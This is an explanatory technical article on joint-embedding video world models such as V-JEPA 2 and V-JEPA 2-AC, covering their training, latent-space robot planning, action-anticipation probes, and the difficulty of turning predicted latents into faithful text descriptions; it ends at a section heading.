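# Connecting joint-embedding video world models to language models, and reading their predicted futures as text

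## Why the predictions of a joint-embedding model cannot be read directly

A world model is a program that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to actions that a robot might take. Many world models generate video that a person can watch. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts arrays of numbers instead of video. It converts images or clips into these arrays and learns to predict the arrays for whatever part of the input is missing, such as a covered region or the next second. The best-known video models of this type are Meta's V-JEPA, which Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, and its larger successor, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*.

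Since 2025, researchers have connected language models to these video models so that people can ask them questions in ordinary language. Most of that work concerns existing video. Turning the model's predictions into sentences would be harder, but it would let a person read what a robot's world model predicts before the robot moves. Whether this can work depends on what the predictions consist of and how training produces them.

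### Encoder, latent and predictor

Given a four-second clip of a hand pushing a cup across a table, V-JEPA 2 first cuts the clip into patches 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep. Sixteen frames at 256 by 256 pixels make 2,048 patches. The encoder, a network with up to a billion parameters, turns each patch into a list of numbers, 1,408 in the largest version. This list is the patch's latent, and the latents of all the patches together are the clip's latent. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single number, and no single number stands for "cup" or "moving left", although the clip's latent as a whole may well determine both.

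Observed latents are the latents that the encoder computes from real video. The predictor is a second, much smaller network, with 22 million parameters in V-JEPA 2's pretraining. It takes the observed latents of the visible patches and markers for the positions of the missing ones, and computes predicted latents for those positions. If the last second of the clip is missing, the model's whole prediction is an array of latents for the patches where the cup will have arrived by then.

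### How training works

One training step of V-JEPA 2 runs as follows.

1. The training program picks several rectangular blocks and removes them from every frame of the clip. In V-JEPA, whose scheme V-JEPA 2 keeps, this takes away about 90% of the patches on average. The blocks run through the whole clip because neighbouring frames look so alike that a gap at a single moment would be too easy to fill.
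2. The encoder computes latents for the patches that remain.
3. The predictor computes a latent for each missing patch.
4. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, processes the complete clip. Its latents at the missing positions are the targets.
5. The program subtracts the targets from the predictions number by number, drops the minus signs and adds up the differences (the L1 distance). It then adjusts the encoder and the predictor so that this sum shrinks.

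Assran and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y}\; \big\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\rVert_1$$

Here *y* is the clip and *x* is the same clip with patches removed. *E* is the encoder with weights θ, *P* is the predictor with weights φ, and Δ marks the positions of the missing patches. The barred θ stands for the averaged weights and "sg" for the stop-gradient. The next paragraphs explain both.

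If a single encoder produced both the predictor's input and its targets, with no further precautions, training could reduce the distance between prediction and target to zero by making the encoder output the same array for every clip, whether it showed a cup, a dog or an empty room. The latents would then carry no information, a failure called collapse.

The stop-gradient blocks the most direct route to collapse. It treats the targets as fixed when the weight updates are computed, so training can reduce the distance only by moving the prediction towards the target. The averaged copy of the encoder keeps the targets steady over time. After each step, its weights become 99.925% of their old value plus 0.075% of the encoder's current value. The copy therefore needs about 900 steps to absorb half of a change in the encoder, in a training run of roughly 250,000 steps.

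Neither device rules out the constant solution, since a constant encoder with a constant copy would still have zero loss. Bardes and colleagues argue that training does not end up there, adapting an argument from an earlier method for images. Their argument assumes a latent of one number and an optimal predictor. Under L1 distance, the best prediction is the median of the target given the visible patches. The remaining error is the spread of the target around that median, and the encoder can reduce this spread only by passing on more information about the video. Bardes and colleagues hypothesize that the slow copy keeps the predictor close to optimal, because the predictor then improves faster than the encoder changes.

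Later work supports this caution. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, acknowledge that the two devices work in practice but note that they have no analytical guarantee. They replace both with a penalty that pushes the latents towards a bell-shaped distribution, which a constant output cannot satisfy. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) uses a frozen target encoder, which makes averaging unnecessary. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports a partial failure in which continued pretraining, meant to specialise a video model in people, ruined its patch-level perception because the targets drifted. The devices that prevent collapse can therefore be replaced, but in all these variants the prediction target is still an array of numbers.

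Predicting the median can also hide less likely outcomes. Suppose that in clips like ours the cup stops at the table's edge 60% of the time and falls off 40% of the time, and that each outcome has one fixed latent. A perfect L1 predictor would output the latent of the cup at the edge, which would contain no information about the possible fall. Real predictors are imperfect and real outcomes vary more than this, but the objective does not train the model to output the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

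In pretraining, the removed blocks span the whole clip, so the predictor mainly practises filling in regions of partly visible frames rather than forecasting. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) notes that the same formula measures error about the future if only the opening frames are visible. But when Bardes and colleagues trained a model with the visible patches restricted to the first six of sixteen frames, its accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising motions, was 49.8%, compared with 67.4% when the removed blocks spanned the whole clip. For robot planning, Assran's team trained a separate predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, which also takes proposed arm movements as input.

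### What is gained by leaving out pixels, and what is lost

Joint-embedding models predict latents because most of what a camera records is not worth predicting. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where a pixel model must predict the position of each blade of grass. In the cup clip, the equivalent would be the grain of the table and the reflections on the cup's glaze. A model that predicts latents can leave such detail out of its targets and use its capacity to predict where the cup is going.

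Bardes and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict latents. With the trained encoders frozen, the latent-predicting network scored 73.7% against the pixel-predicting network's 68.6% on Kinetics-400, a test of recognising actions, and 74.8% against 73.3% on the image test ImageNet. Its advantage was smallest on Something-Something v2, the test that depends most on motion, where it scored 66.2% against 66.0%.

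Training a JEPA never produces an image or a sentence. If a video generator predicts a cup that passes through the table, anyone can see the mistake, but a JEPA that predicts the same thing outputs an array that looks like any other. Liu (2026), in the single-author preprint *Probing the Latent World*, describes this as the loss of the visual check that generative models offer. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), such a latent should be judged by whether it represents the aspects of the world that matter for the future, not by whether it can regenerate the image. Training may therefore discard a detail that a person would want to ask about, such as the writing on the cup. Later tools cannot recover a discarded detail, so anything they output about it is made up.

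Researchers who want to see what a joint-embedding model predicts have to train an extra component afterwards. One option is a decoder that turns latents back into pixels. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains one because JEPAs have no generative part. Bardes and colleagues trained a decoder that received only the predicted latents of the missing regions, and ran it several times with different random seeds. They attribute features that stay the same across the resulting pictures to the prediction, and those that vary to the decoder. The pictures agreed with the visible surroundings and showed consistent motion, but the positions of objects varied between samples.

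Another option is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on latents to test whether a given fact, such as "the cup is moving", can be recovered from them. Each probe tests for one fact chosen in advance, and a negative result is little evidence that the latents lack that fact. Bardes and colleagues warn that their training objective gives no reason to expect facts to be linearly separable in the latents. When they replaced plain averaging of the patch latents with a small trained network that weights them, accuracy on Kinetics-400 rose from 56.7% to 73.7% with the encoder unchanged, so the latents already contained information that the simpler method had missed. A positive result shows that the fact is recoverable, but it doesn't show whether the predictor uses it.

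### Connecting a language model

A language model offers what a probe cannot, an answer to a question that nobody fixed beforehand. The connection is simpler than one might expect. A language model splits text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a list of numbers of a set length; everything after that is arithmetic on these lists. Nothing in the arithmetic requires that a list come from a word. A projector is a small trained network that converts each latent into a list of the right length, and the program places the results alongside the words of the question. (Some papers call it a bridge. In *LeVJEPA* "projector" means something else, a part of the training machinery that Kuhn and colleagues discard afterwards.)

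The projector has to learn which latents go with which words, and it learns this from captions. Assran and colleagues built such a system to answer questions about observed video. They first trained the projector alone on captioned images, then trained the larger system on questions and answers about images and video. In their largest run, each frame entered the language model as 288 lists of numbers. The sentences the language model produces are text readouts.

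A language model can answer questions about a video without using the video. If it is asked what happens to a cup after a hand pushes it, "it slides across the table" is a good answer for most clips. The language prior is what the model would answer from the question and its general knowledge alone. Liu calls this an attribution problem, because when an attached language model gives a fluent and correct description, we can't tell from the description alone how much came from the latents and how much from the language model. Liu argues this without measuring it, having attached no language model. Liu instead sorts latents into eight discrete symbols without any language, which avoids the prior but loses much of the content. The symbols differed reliably between types of action, but they carried at most 3.9% of the information that eight symbols could carry.

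### Three tasks and two standards

"Describing what the model sees" can refer to several tasks, including describing observed video and describing a predicted future. To describe observed video, a language model receives observed latents and produces a sentence such as "a hand has pushed the cup to the middle of the table", which anyone with the clip can check. To describe a predicted future, it receives predicted latents and produces a sentence such as "the cup will stop at the edge". When a person reads that sentence, there is no clip to compare it with, and the event may never happen if the person decides against the action.

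Explaining why a planner chose a plan requires information about the plans it rejected. V-JEPA 2-AC chooses between candidate arm movements by comparing how close their predicted latents come to the latent of a goal image. Even a flawless description of the chosen future would contain nothing about the rejected ones. A language model could still write a plausible reason, such as "pushing from the right would have tipped the cup", even if the planner had never evaluated a push from the right.

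A text readout of a prediction is accurate if it matches what happens in the world. It is faithful if it describes what the latent encodes, whether or not that is correct, and changes when the encoded content changes.

A readout can be faithful to a model's prediction without being accurate about the world. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC one real frame of a robot arm with a cup, along with the movements the arm actually made, and computed a rollout, in which each predicted latent serves as input for the next. When they decoded the rollout into pictures, the cup in the last picture was slightly lower than it was in reality. If a language model replaced the picture decoder, a faithful readout would give this lower position, which is inaccurate because the prediction itself was wrong. A readout that gave the true position would be accurate but unfaithful. The faithful readout is more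 useful to someone deciding whether to let the arm move, because it exposes the error the planner is about to act on.

Even here, the evidence about the latent comes through another trained component, the decoder. It was trained only on observed latents, and the team applied it to predicted ones without further training. They also decoded the observed latents of the same frames for comparison, and the result suggests that the predictor probably displaced the cup. Some of the shift could still come from the decoder, since it was not trained on predicted latents.

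The same experiments provide a better template for testing faithfulness. The team ran one sequence of arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the decoded pictures, the cup moves with the gripper only when the gripper is closed. A faithful text readout would have to change in the same way between the two runs. Checking a readout against what later happened cannot replace this test, because a sentence that comes entirely from the language model's prior will often be true.

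## V-JEPA 2-AC: what a plan consists of when a robot plans in latents

In the gripper comparison, Assran and colleagues chose the arm movements themselves. When V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot, a search program finds the movements by running thousands of candidates through the predictor. How much of a plan there is to read depends on a few search settings, mainly how far ahead the search looks.

### Training a predictor on robot video

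V-JEPA 2-AC freezes the pretrained V-JEPA 2 encoder and trains only a new predictor, a network of about 300 million parameters. Because the targets are fixed, this stage of training needs no precautions against collapse, but the predictor can only forecast what the encoder already represents.

V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on under 62 hours of Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steered a Franka Panda arm by remote control. The training set had about 23,000 recordings, including failed attempts, and training used no task labels or rewards. Each training clip has 16 frames at four frames per second. Each frame comes with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, so "5 cm to the left while closing the gripper" is a single action.

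The encoder processes each frame separately and divides it into a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers each. One frame's latent therefore has 360,448 numbers. From the latents, gripper states and actions so far, the predictor computes the latent of the next frame. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher-forcing}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \big\lVert P_\phi\big((a_t, s_t, E(x_t))_{t\le k}\big) - E(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

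$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rollout}} = \big\lVert P_\phi(a_{1:2}, s_1, z_1) - z_3 \big\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is a frame, *z* its observed latent, *s* the gripper state and *a* the action. With teacher forcing, the predictor receives the true latents up to frame *k* and predicts only frame *k* + 1. A rollout is harder because errors carry over from one step to the next. For the rollout loss, the predictor therefore receives the first frame and two actions, and uses its own prediction for the second frame to predict the third, where the loss penalises the error. Training rollouts stop at two steps, and Assran and colleagues report that accuracy falls as rollouts get longer.

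### Choosing the next movement

Suppose the robot should bring its gripper to a cup. A person supplies a photograph of the gripper at the cup, and the encoder turns this goal image and the current camera frame into latents. The search then looks for the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \big\lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \big\rVert_1$$

The left side is the energy, a common term in this field for a score to minimize. *P* now stands for the latent predicted at the end of a rollout, after *T* actions from the current frame, and *z* with the subscript *g* is the latent of the goal image. The energy is the L1 distance between the two latents.

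The planner cannot try every possible action, so it searches with the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997.

1. The program draws 800 candidate actions at random. Each coordinate of an action comes from its own bell curve, which starts with mean zero and variance one.
2. The predictor computes the resulting latent for every candidate, and the program computes the energies.
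3. The program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest energy. It moves the bell curves to the mean of these ten and sets their width to match the spread.
4. It draws 800 new candidates from the adjusted curves. After ten rounds it returns the centre of the curves as the chosen action.

The robot carries out that action, the camera takes a new frame, and the search restarts from scratch. The team also capped each action at a gripper displacement of about 13 cm to keep the predictor close to its training data.

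In the robot experiments, the planning horizon *T* was 1. The team found a single step sufficient because its tasks were "relatively greedy", meaning that each good movement also brings the scene closer to the goal image. Longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time. At any moment, the system's plan therefore consisted of the next movement and a predicted latent for the frame after it, both of which were discarded a few seconds later. The plan never covered the whole task of picking up the cup and carrying it somewhere.

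The planner may not have computed even that one latent for the action the robot performs, because the search returns the centre of the final bell curves, which may not match any of the 8,000 candidates it scored. A tool that describes the predicted outcome would have to run the predictor once more on the chosen action. Otherwise, it would be describing the outcome of a similar candidate.

### How well it worked on real arms

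The team ran the same weights on Franka arms in two labs. Neither lab appears in Droid, and nobody collected training data in either. One low-resolution colour camera supplied the images. Each task had ten trials per lab, and the object's location and the arm's starting pose varied between trials.

One of the two baselines was Octo, which maps images directly to actions and was trained on over a million recorded robot trajectories. The team tuned it further on all of Droid. Octo does not predict the future, so it has no prediction to read. The other was Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters. The team tuned it to take robot actions as input and used it with the same search, but only in the second lab.

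| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick and place cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

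With only ten trials, eight successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 45% and 97%. The gaps on the cup tasks are large enough to be meaningful despite this uncertainty, but the difference on moving with the box (75% against 70%) is not. The cup is easiest to hold with one finger inside the rim, and a slightly inaccurate movement misses the rim. When that happens, either the predictor forecast a successful grasp that didn't occur, or the search found no action with a better forecast. The camera records the same failure in both cases, so only the predicted latent would distinguish them.

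Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose one action with 80 candidates per round, or about 0.3 seconds per prediction. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 candidates per round, or about 2 milliseconds per prediction. The success rates therefore compare the models at unequal search effort. Cosmos might have done better with ten times the candidates, but each action would then have taken 40 minutes to choose. This difference in speed explains why a robotics team would accept predictions that nobody can watch. A full pick-and-place run takes 18 actions, which require just under five minutes of planning in latents and more than an hour with generated video.

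Pick-and-place is also the task where a person did part of the planning, by dividing it into stages. To place a cup, the gripper first has to go down to where the cup stands. This may take it away from its position in the final image, so a search that looks one step ahead would not select that move. The team therefore supplied three photographs: the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. The program used the first as its goal for 4 movements, the second for the next 10 and the third for the last 4.

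### What an onlooker can see

Someone standing next to the robot with access to the program's records could inspect several things before each movement:

- the goal images, which a person supplied;
- the chosen action, seven numbers that convert easily into "6 cm left, 2 cm down, gripper closing";
- the energy of the candidates, including the rejected ones.

They could not inspect the predicted scene. The search computes 8,000 predicted latents per movement, close to 2.9 billion numbers, and reduces each latent to a single energy. The energies rank the candidates but don't show how each prediction differs from the goal. A small misplacement of the whole arm and a cup lying on its side could produce the same energy, since it is summed over all 256 patches and a cup fills only a few of them. Splitting the sum by patch would show roughly where the prediction and goal disagree, but not what is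 wrong there.

The chosen action can also be misleading. In one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 cm along one axis, but the energy was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. Camera placement caused a more systematic error. The model isn't given the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which way "left" points. The team moved the camera around the table and compared the actions V-JEPA 2-AC inferred with random movements the arm had actually made. The inferred directions rotated away from the true ones almost in proportion to the camera's angle. For movements of about 5 cm, the average error was 1.6 cm. The team had tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one for the experiments. An error caused by camera placement can't be detected from the energy, only by comparing the predicted scene with the scene after the movement.

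The team addressed this problem with the picture decoder described earlier, which turned the rollouts with the cup into images. The decoder plays no part in planning. The team designed it as a tool for examining rollouts, so they kept the network simple and had it decode one frame at a time without random sampling. It has less freedom to invent plausible detail than a generative decoder, but its images are blurry, which Assran and colleagues attribute partly to its low capacity. In the decoded rollouts, the arm moves while the shelf and the untouched objects stay where they are. These rollouts are several steps long, whereas during the robot trials there was only ever one predicted frame to decode.

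### Longer plans, and subgoals that no person supplies

The later *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) plans over longer horizons than V-JEPA 2-AC, towards a single goal image, on tasks that include pick-and-place with a real Franka arm. It keeps the frozen encoder (a newer version, V-JEPA 2.1), the L1 distance to a goal latent and the cross-entropy method, but trains predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 robot datasets. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. The paper's main metric is the error between rollouts and the latents of what actually happened. This error correlates strongly with planning success, which makes it useful for choosing a model, but it can't be used to check an individual plan in advance because it can be computed only after the outcome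 is observed.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduces HWM, which replaces the photographs of intermediate stages with predicted latents. A high-level planner predicts in long steps towards the goal and passes its predicted latents to a low-level planner as subgoals. Given one goal image, HWM succeeded in 70% of pick-and-place attempts on a Franka arm, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in none. V-JEPA 2-AC reached 65% to 80% in a different experiment where it was given three photographs, which suggests that much of that success depended on the person who took them.

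In HWM both planners use one kind of latent. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, give each level its own encoder, predictor and latents, and train all levels together. With two levels, planning proceeds as follows. The upper planner searches over macro-actions, short lists of numbers that each summarise several steps of movement, until its last predicted latent is close to the goal. The first latent along that path becomes the subgoal. The lower planner then searches for real movements whose predicted result matches it:

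$$\min_{a}\; \big\lVert E^{(2)}\big(\hat z^{(1)}\big) - \hat z^{(2),*}_{1} \big\rVert_2^2$$

The upper encoder *E*⁽²⁾ converts the lower level's prediction into an upper-level latent so that the two levels can be compared, and the asterisk marks the path that the upper planner selected. Unlike arm movements, macro-actions have no natural limits, so the program restricts the search to the range of macro-actions that occurred in training. Without such a limit, the upper planner could choose a subgoal that the robot cannot reach.

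In AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze, the single-level planner succeeded in 18% of attempts, while the three-level planner succeeded in 73% and used less computation. But on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, success fell from 40% with one level to 17% with three. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is short training episodes, which left the three-level model with 58% of the usual training data.

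In the hierarchy, each subgoal is a single latent that represents the next stage of the task. The lower planner steers towards it, so a correct description of the subgoal would tell a person what the robot is about to attempt. V-JEPA 2-AC with a horizon of one has nothing comparable. However, the intermediate stages are now arrays of numbers rather than photographs.

The upper levels also leave things out. Zhang and colleagues trained small probe networks on the latents at each level. In AntMaze, the robot's position was recoverable at every level, but the pose of its legs became harder to recover at higher levels. In a second simulation, a dot had to travel between four rooms while another dot moved independently and occasionally jumped to a random place. The upper levels kept the first dot's position and lost much of the information about the second's. This helps planning, because the second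 dot is unpredictable over long strides and irrelevant to the task. In a workshop, however, a person's hand would be such an object, and a description of the upper-level plan could not include it if the latents did not. The effect appeared in data where some parts of the scene change at least three times as fast as others, but hardly at all in the three manipulation datasets, which include Droid. So for robot arms, the upper level does not yet provide a simpler plan that would be easier to put into words.

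Zhang and colleagues also trained decoders, for visualisation only, and used them on plans for 16 Droid clips. Droid is a set of recordings, so no robot could carry out these plans. Instead, the team scored each plan by how closely the gripper's planned path followed the human operator's, with 0% for a plan no better than standing still and 100% for an identical path. The scores ranged from 0% to 75%. In the decoded pictures, the gripper moves down towards the object instead of heading straight for its final position, even in the plan that scored 0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the low score did not mean the plan lacked any information about where the object was.

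The pictures do contain something that the score leaves out, but the same case can be read another way. The score comes from the planned movements, and the picture comes from the predicted latents. If the movements do not follow the operator's path to the object but the decoded prediction still shows the gripper approaching it, the predictor may have been wrong about where those movements lead. Deciding between the two readings would require running the plan on a robot.

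## Action anticipation: naming the next action from predicted latents

Assran and colleagues also used V-JEPA 2's predictions to name a cook's next action. A small trained network receives latents for four seconds of cooking video and a predicted latent for a moment one second later, then picks the next action from a fixed list. When Meta announced the model, it cited this result as an example of V-JEPA 2's ability to understand and predict. The paper's appendix supports a more modest interpretation, because the network does nearly as well without the predicted latent.

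### The task and the score

Epic-Kitchens-100 contains 100 hours of cooking video, filmed from the cook's viewpoint in 45 kitchens. Annotators marked where each action starts and ends and labelled it with a verb and a noun, such as "wash sink". The labels use 97 verbs and 300 nouns, which form 3,568 actions. In the test, the model receives a clip that ends one second before an action starts and must predict the verb, the noun and the combined action.

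Someone standing at a sink with a sponge might wash the sink, rinse the sponge or turn on the water, so the benchmark accepts five guesses. The score is the mean-class recall-at-5:

$$\text{recall-at-5} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{h_c}{n_c}$$

Here *C* is the set of labels, *n* is the number of test clips with label *c*, and *h* is the number of those clips for which *c* is among the model's five highest-ranked labels. Every label counts equally, however rare. A program that always answered with the five most common verbs would score 100% on those five and 0% on the rest, or about 5% overall. A score of 39.7 means that the correct label is among the top five about 40% of the time, averaged over the action labels, and the first guess is right less often than that.

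### What the probe receives

For each clip, the system works as follows.

1. The encoder computes observed latents for 32 frames, which cover four seconds.
2. The predictor takes these latents and position markers for a frame one second after the clip, and computes the predicted latent of that frame. This is the small predictor from pretraining, which takes no actions as input.
3. The program joins the observed and predicted latents into one long sequence.
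4. An attentive probe reads the sequence and gives every verb, noun and action a score.

An attentive probe is a weighting network like the one Bardes and colleagues used instead of plain averaging. The first three layers of this probe let the latents in the sequence exchange information. The fourth has three learned queries, one each for verb, noun and action. Each query assigns a weight to every latent, and the weighted average goes to a linear classifier. Training adjusts the probe while the encoder and predictor stay frozen.

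Common actions far outnumber rare ones in the training data, so the team used a focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right. With their settings, an example counts for one hundredth of its usual weight when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%. They also varied the gap between the clip and the action from 0.25 to 1.75 seconds during training, but kept it at one second in the test.

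The probe therefore combines encoder and predictor outputs, but its design does not force it to use the predicted ones. At the higher of the two resolutions tested, the 32 frames yield 9,216 observed patch latents. If the predicted frame fills one time slot, it adds 576 latents, about 6% of the sequence.

### Results for V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the next version of the model. The table gives recall-at-5 in percent on the validation set for both versions and for three earlier systems built for action anticipation. InAViT explicitly models how hands and objects interact, while Video-LLaMA and PlausiVL use large language models.

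| Model | Parameters | Verb | Noun | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InAViT | 160 million | 51.9 | 52.0 | 25.8 |
| Video-LLaMA | 7 billion | 52.9 | 52.0 | 26.0 |
| PlausiVL | 8 billion | 55.6 | 54.2 | 27.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 300 million | 57.8 | 53.8 | 32.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 600 million | 59.2 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 61.2 | 55.7 | 38.0 |
| V-JEPA 2, higher resolution | 1 billion | 63.6 | 57.1 | 39.7 |
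| V-JEPA 2.1, higher resolution | 1 billion | 63.6 | 56.2 | 38.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, higher resolution | 2 billion | 64.3 | 59.9 | 40.8 |

V-JEPA 2's best action score, 39.7, is 12.1 points above PlausiVL's, a relative gain of 44%. The lead is smaller for nouns (2.9 points) than for verbs (8 points), and the smallest V-JEPA 2 model scored slightly below PlausiVL on nouns. Some of the lead may come from the choice of pretraining videos. Assran and colleagues filtered a large pool of YouTube videos to resemble several target datasets, including the Epic-Kitchens training set. They made sure the pool contained no videos from the validation sets.

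Performance rose by 3.8 points when the model grew from 300 to 600 million parameters, but by only 1.5 when it grew from 600 million to a billion, although Assran's team describes the growth as linear in model size. The higher resolution added another 1.7 points.

V-JEPA 2.1 applies the prediction loss to the visible patches as well as the hidden ones, so each latent better describes its own location in the picture. At equal size, its action anticipation score was 1.3 points lower than V-JEPA 2's. Only the model with 2 billion parameters set a new record, 1.1 points above the old one, and its largest gain was on nouns.

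Recall drops sharply when the gap before the action grows from one second to two, four and ten seconds. Assran and colleagues expected this, because a cook can do many different things within ten seconds. Some of the predictions marked wrong at that gap are therefore reasonable guesses that did not come true.

The paper's examples show the same difficulty at one second. In one clip, the model correctly ranked "wash sink" first. Its other guesses included "turn on water" and "clean wall", both plausible with a tap and a wall in view, and "rinse sponge", which the cook was already doing. In a clip where the model failed, the action involved a tea package, and the guesses included "close door" and "put down spices package". Across the validation set, the model most often got the verb, noun and action all correct, and its most common kinds of failure all included a wrong action. Because separate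 classifiers predict the verb, the noun and the action, the predicted action can also contradict the other two.

V-JEPA 2's predictor computes only one latent for the future frame. The probe then ranks the actions in this list, using what it learned from labelled examples about which actions tend to occur in such scenes. "Turn on water" in second place therefore does not mean that V-JEPA 2 predicted a second future.

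### Whether the label comes from the prediction

Assran and colleagues trained probes on the encoder's output alone, on the predictor's output alone, and on both. The encoder's output alone was competitive, and adding the predictor's output improved results slightly but consistently for verbs, nouns and actions. The predictor's output alone did much worse than the encoder's, though its score was far from trivial. They conclude that the benchmark "mostly requires strong semantic understanding, as opposed to forecasting capabilities".

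This is strong evidence against treating the 39.7 as a score for reading predicted futures. A probe can infer the next action from the sponge, the sink and the moving hand, without any predicted latent. The weak result for the predictor alone is harder to interpret, because its probe received one future frame while the encoder's probe received four seconds of video. The smaller input may partly explain the gap.

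A good score for the predictor alone wouldn't settle the matter either. A kitchen changes little in one second, so a predicted latent that only copied the present scene would still encode the sink and the sponge. The predictor computes its output from the observed latents, so it can't add information about the clip that they lack. But it has been trained to predict how scenes develop, which may make the next action easier for a small probe to extract from its output.

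Hui Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison for *Human-JEPA*, using a probe to classify 120 types of human action from the first half of each clip. With the 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2.1, accuracy fell from 78.91% using the encoder alone to 75.93% with the predictor added. This is probably because Mur-Labadia and colleagues trained that model to imitate their 2-billion-parameter model. Its predictor learned to output the larger model's latents, while its encoder produces its own, so the probe received two different kinds of latents in one sequence. The two larger models in the table above were not trained this way, so the result does not carry over to their Epic-Kitchens scores.

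Wei's team then tested their own predictor, which they had trained to forecast in its encoder's latent space. Adding it barely changed accuracy, from 79.93% to 79.99%, even though its forecasts were better than a copy of the present. On 20 held-out clips, the team compared the predictor's output for the unseen second half with the latents of what actually followed. The average similarity was 0.873, where 1 means the same direction, against 0.798 for repeating the last observed latent. The advantage grew from 0.057 at half a second to 0.087 at two seconds. Twenty clips is a small sample, but the results indicate that accuracy at naming actions is a poor measure of whether a predicted latent contains a real forecast.

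Other results show how well systems can name future events without predicted latents. Mur-Labadia and colleagues used the Ego4D benchmark, where a system must mark the object that a person will touch next, name it, name the action and predict the time until contact to within a quarter of a second. Their trained detector received only the encoder's output and reached a mean average precision of 7.71, compared with 5.67 for the best earlier method. Under the same procedure, DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images, reached 5.44, not far below the 6.02 of a V-JEPA 2 encoder of similar size. DINOv2 was better at locating the object and predicting the noun and verb, but V-JEPA 2 was better at predicting when contact would happen, which depends on motion.

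Predicted latents seem to matter more when the output is a movement. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller that uses the predictor's features, with a frozen encoder. Compared with a version that used only the context, training the controller to predict future latents raised success from 92.55% to 97.25% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and from 65.86% to 79.25% on the harder LIBERO-Plus. Another version kept the inputs for the future but was not trained on future latents. It reached 91.65% and 68.81%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict rather than from the extra inputs. The Epic-Kitchens comparison had no such control, so its small gain from adding the predictor could partly reflect the additional processing.

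Two entries to the 2026 Epic-Kitchens challenge, *TAP-JEPA* (2026) and *JFAA* (2026), use a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 and again feed observed and predicted latents to the probe together. Both then combine the scores of several trained probes, which may well improve the labels. However, we still can't tell from a correct label whether it came from the observed latents or the predicted ones.

### Fixed labels and free text

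A fixed list of labels makes scoring simple. A prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the five guesses, so laboratories that run the same test can compare their scores directly. If a language model answered in its own words, someone would have to decide whether "rinse out the basin" means the same as "wash sink", and a lenient judge would give a higher score than a strict one. Easier scoring has led researchers to restrict more flexible systems to fixed labels. *How You Move Tells What You'll Do* (2026) describes a predictor that normally works with an open vocabulary of short actions. To test it on Epic-Kitchens, its developers adapted it to predict embeddings of the dataset's own labels.

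The list also removes language priors as a source of error, because the probe isn't trained on general text. The probe can still rely on correlations in its labeled training data. If most training clips that show a sponge near a sink lead to washing, it can output "wash" without detecting any sign of washing in the latents.

The serious drawback is that the action classifier cannot name an event outside its list of labels. Suppose V-JEPA 2 correctly predicts that a cup will slide off the counter, but the training labels contain no action for this. The probe will still return its five highest-scoring labels, perhaps including "take cup" and "put down cup". Assran and colleagues list this among the limitations, since a system trained on fixed categories cannot name new ones. The separate verb and noun classifiers help a little. Their 97 verbs and 300 nouns allow 29,100 pairs, of which only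 about one in eight is a listed action, so together they could name a pair that the action classifier has no label for. However, they could not name a verb or an object missing from their lists, and nothing ensures that their answers belong together.

Even a complete list of actions would leave out much of what a person needs to know before approving a robot's plan. The label "pour water" applies whether the water ends up in the glass or on the floor. Epic-Kitchens tests whether a model can predict the action, but when V-JEPA 2-AC plans a movement, the action is already available as seven numbers, and a person still needs to know how it will affect the cup. A list of outcomes would have to include accidents in advance, and the accidents most worth a warning are often ones nobody thought to list.

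## V-JEPA 2 with Llama: answering questions about observed video

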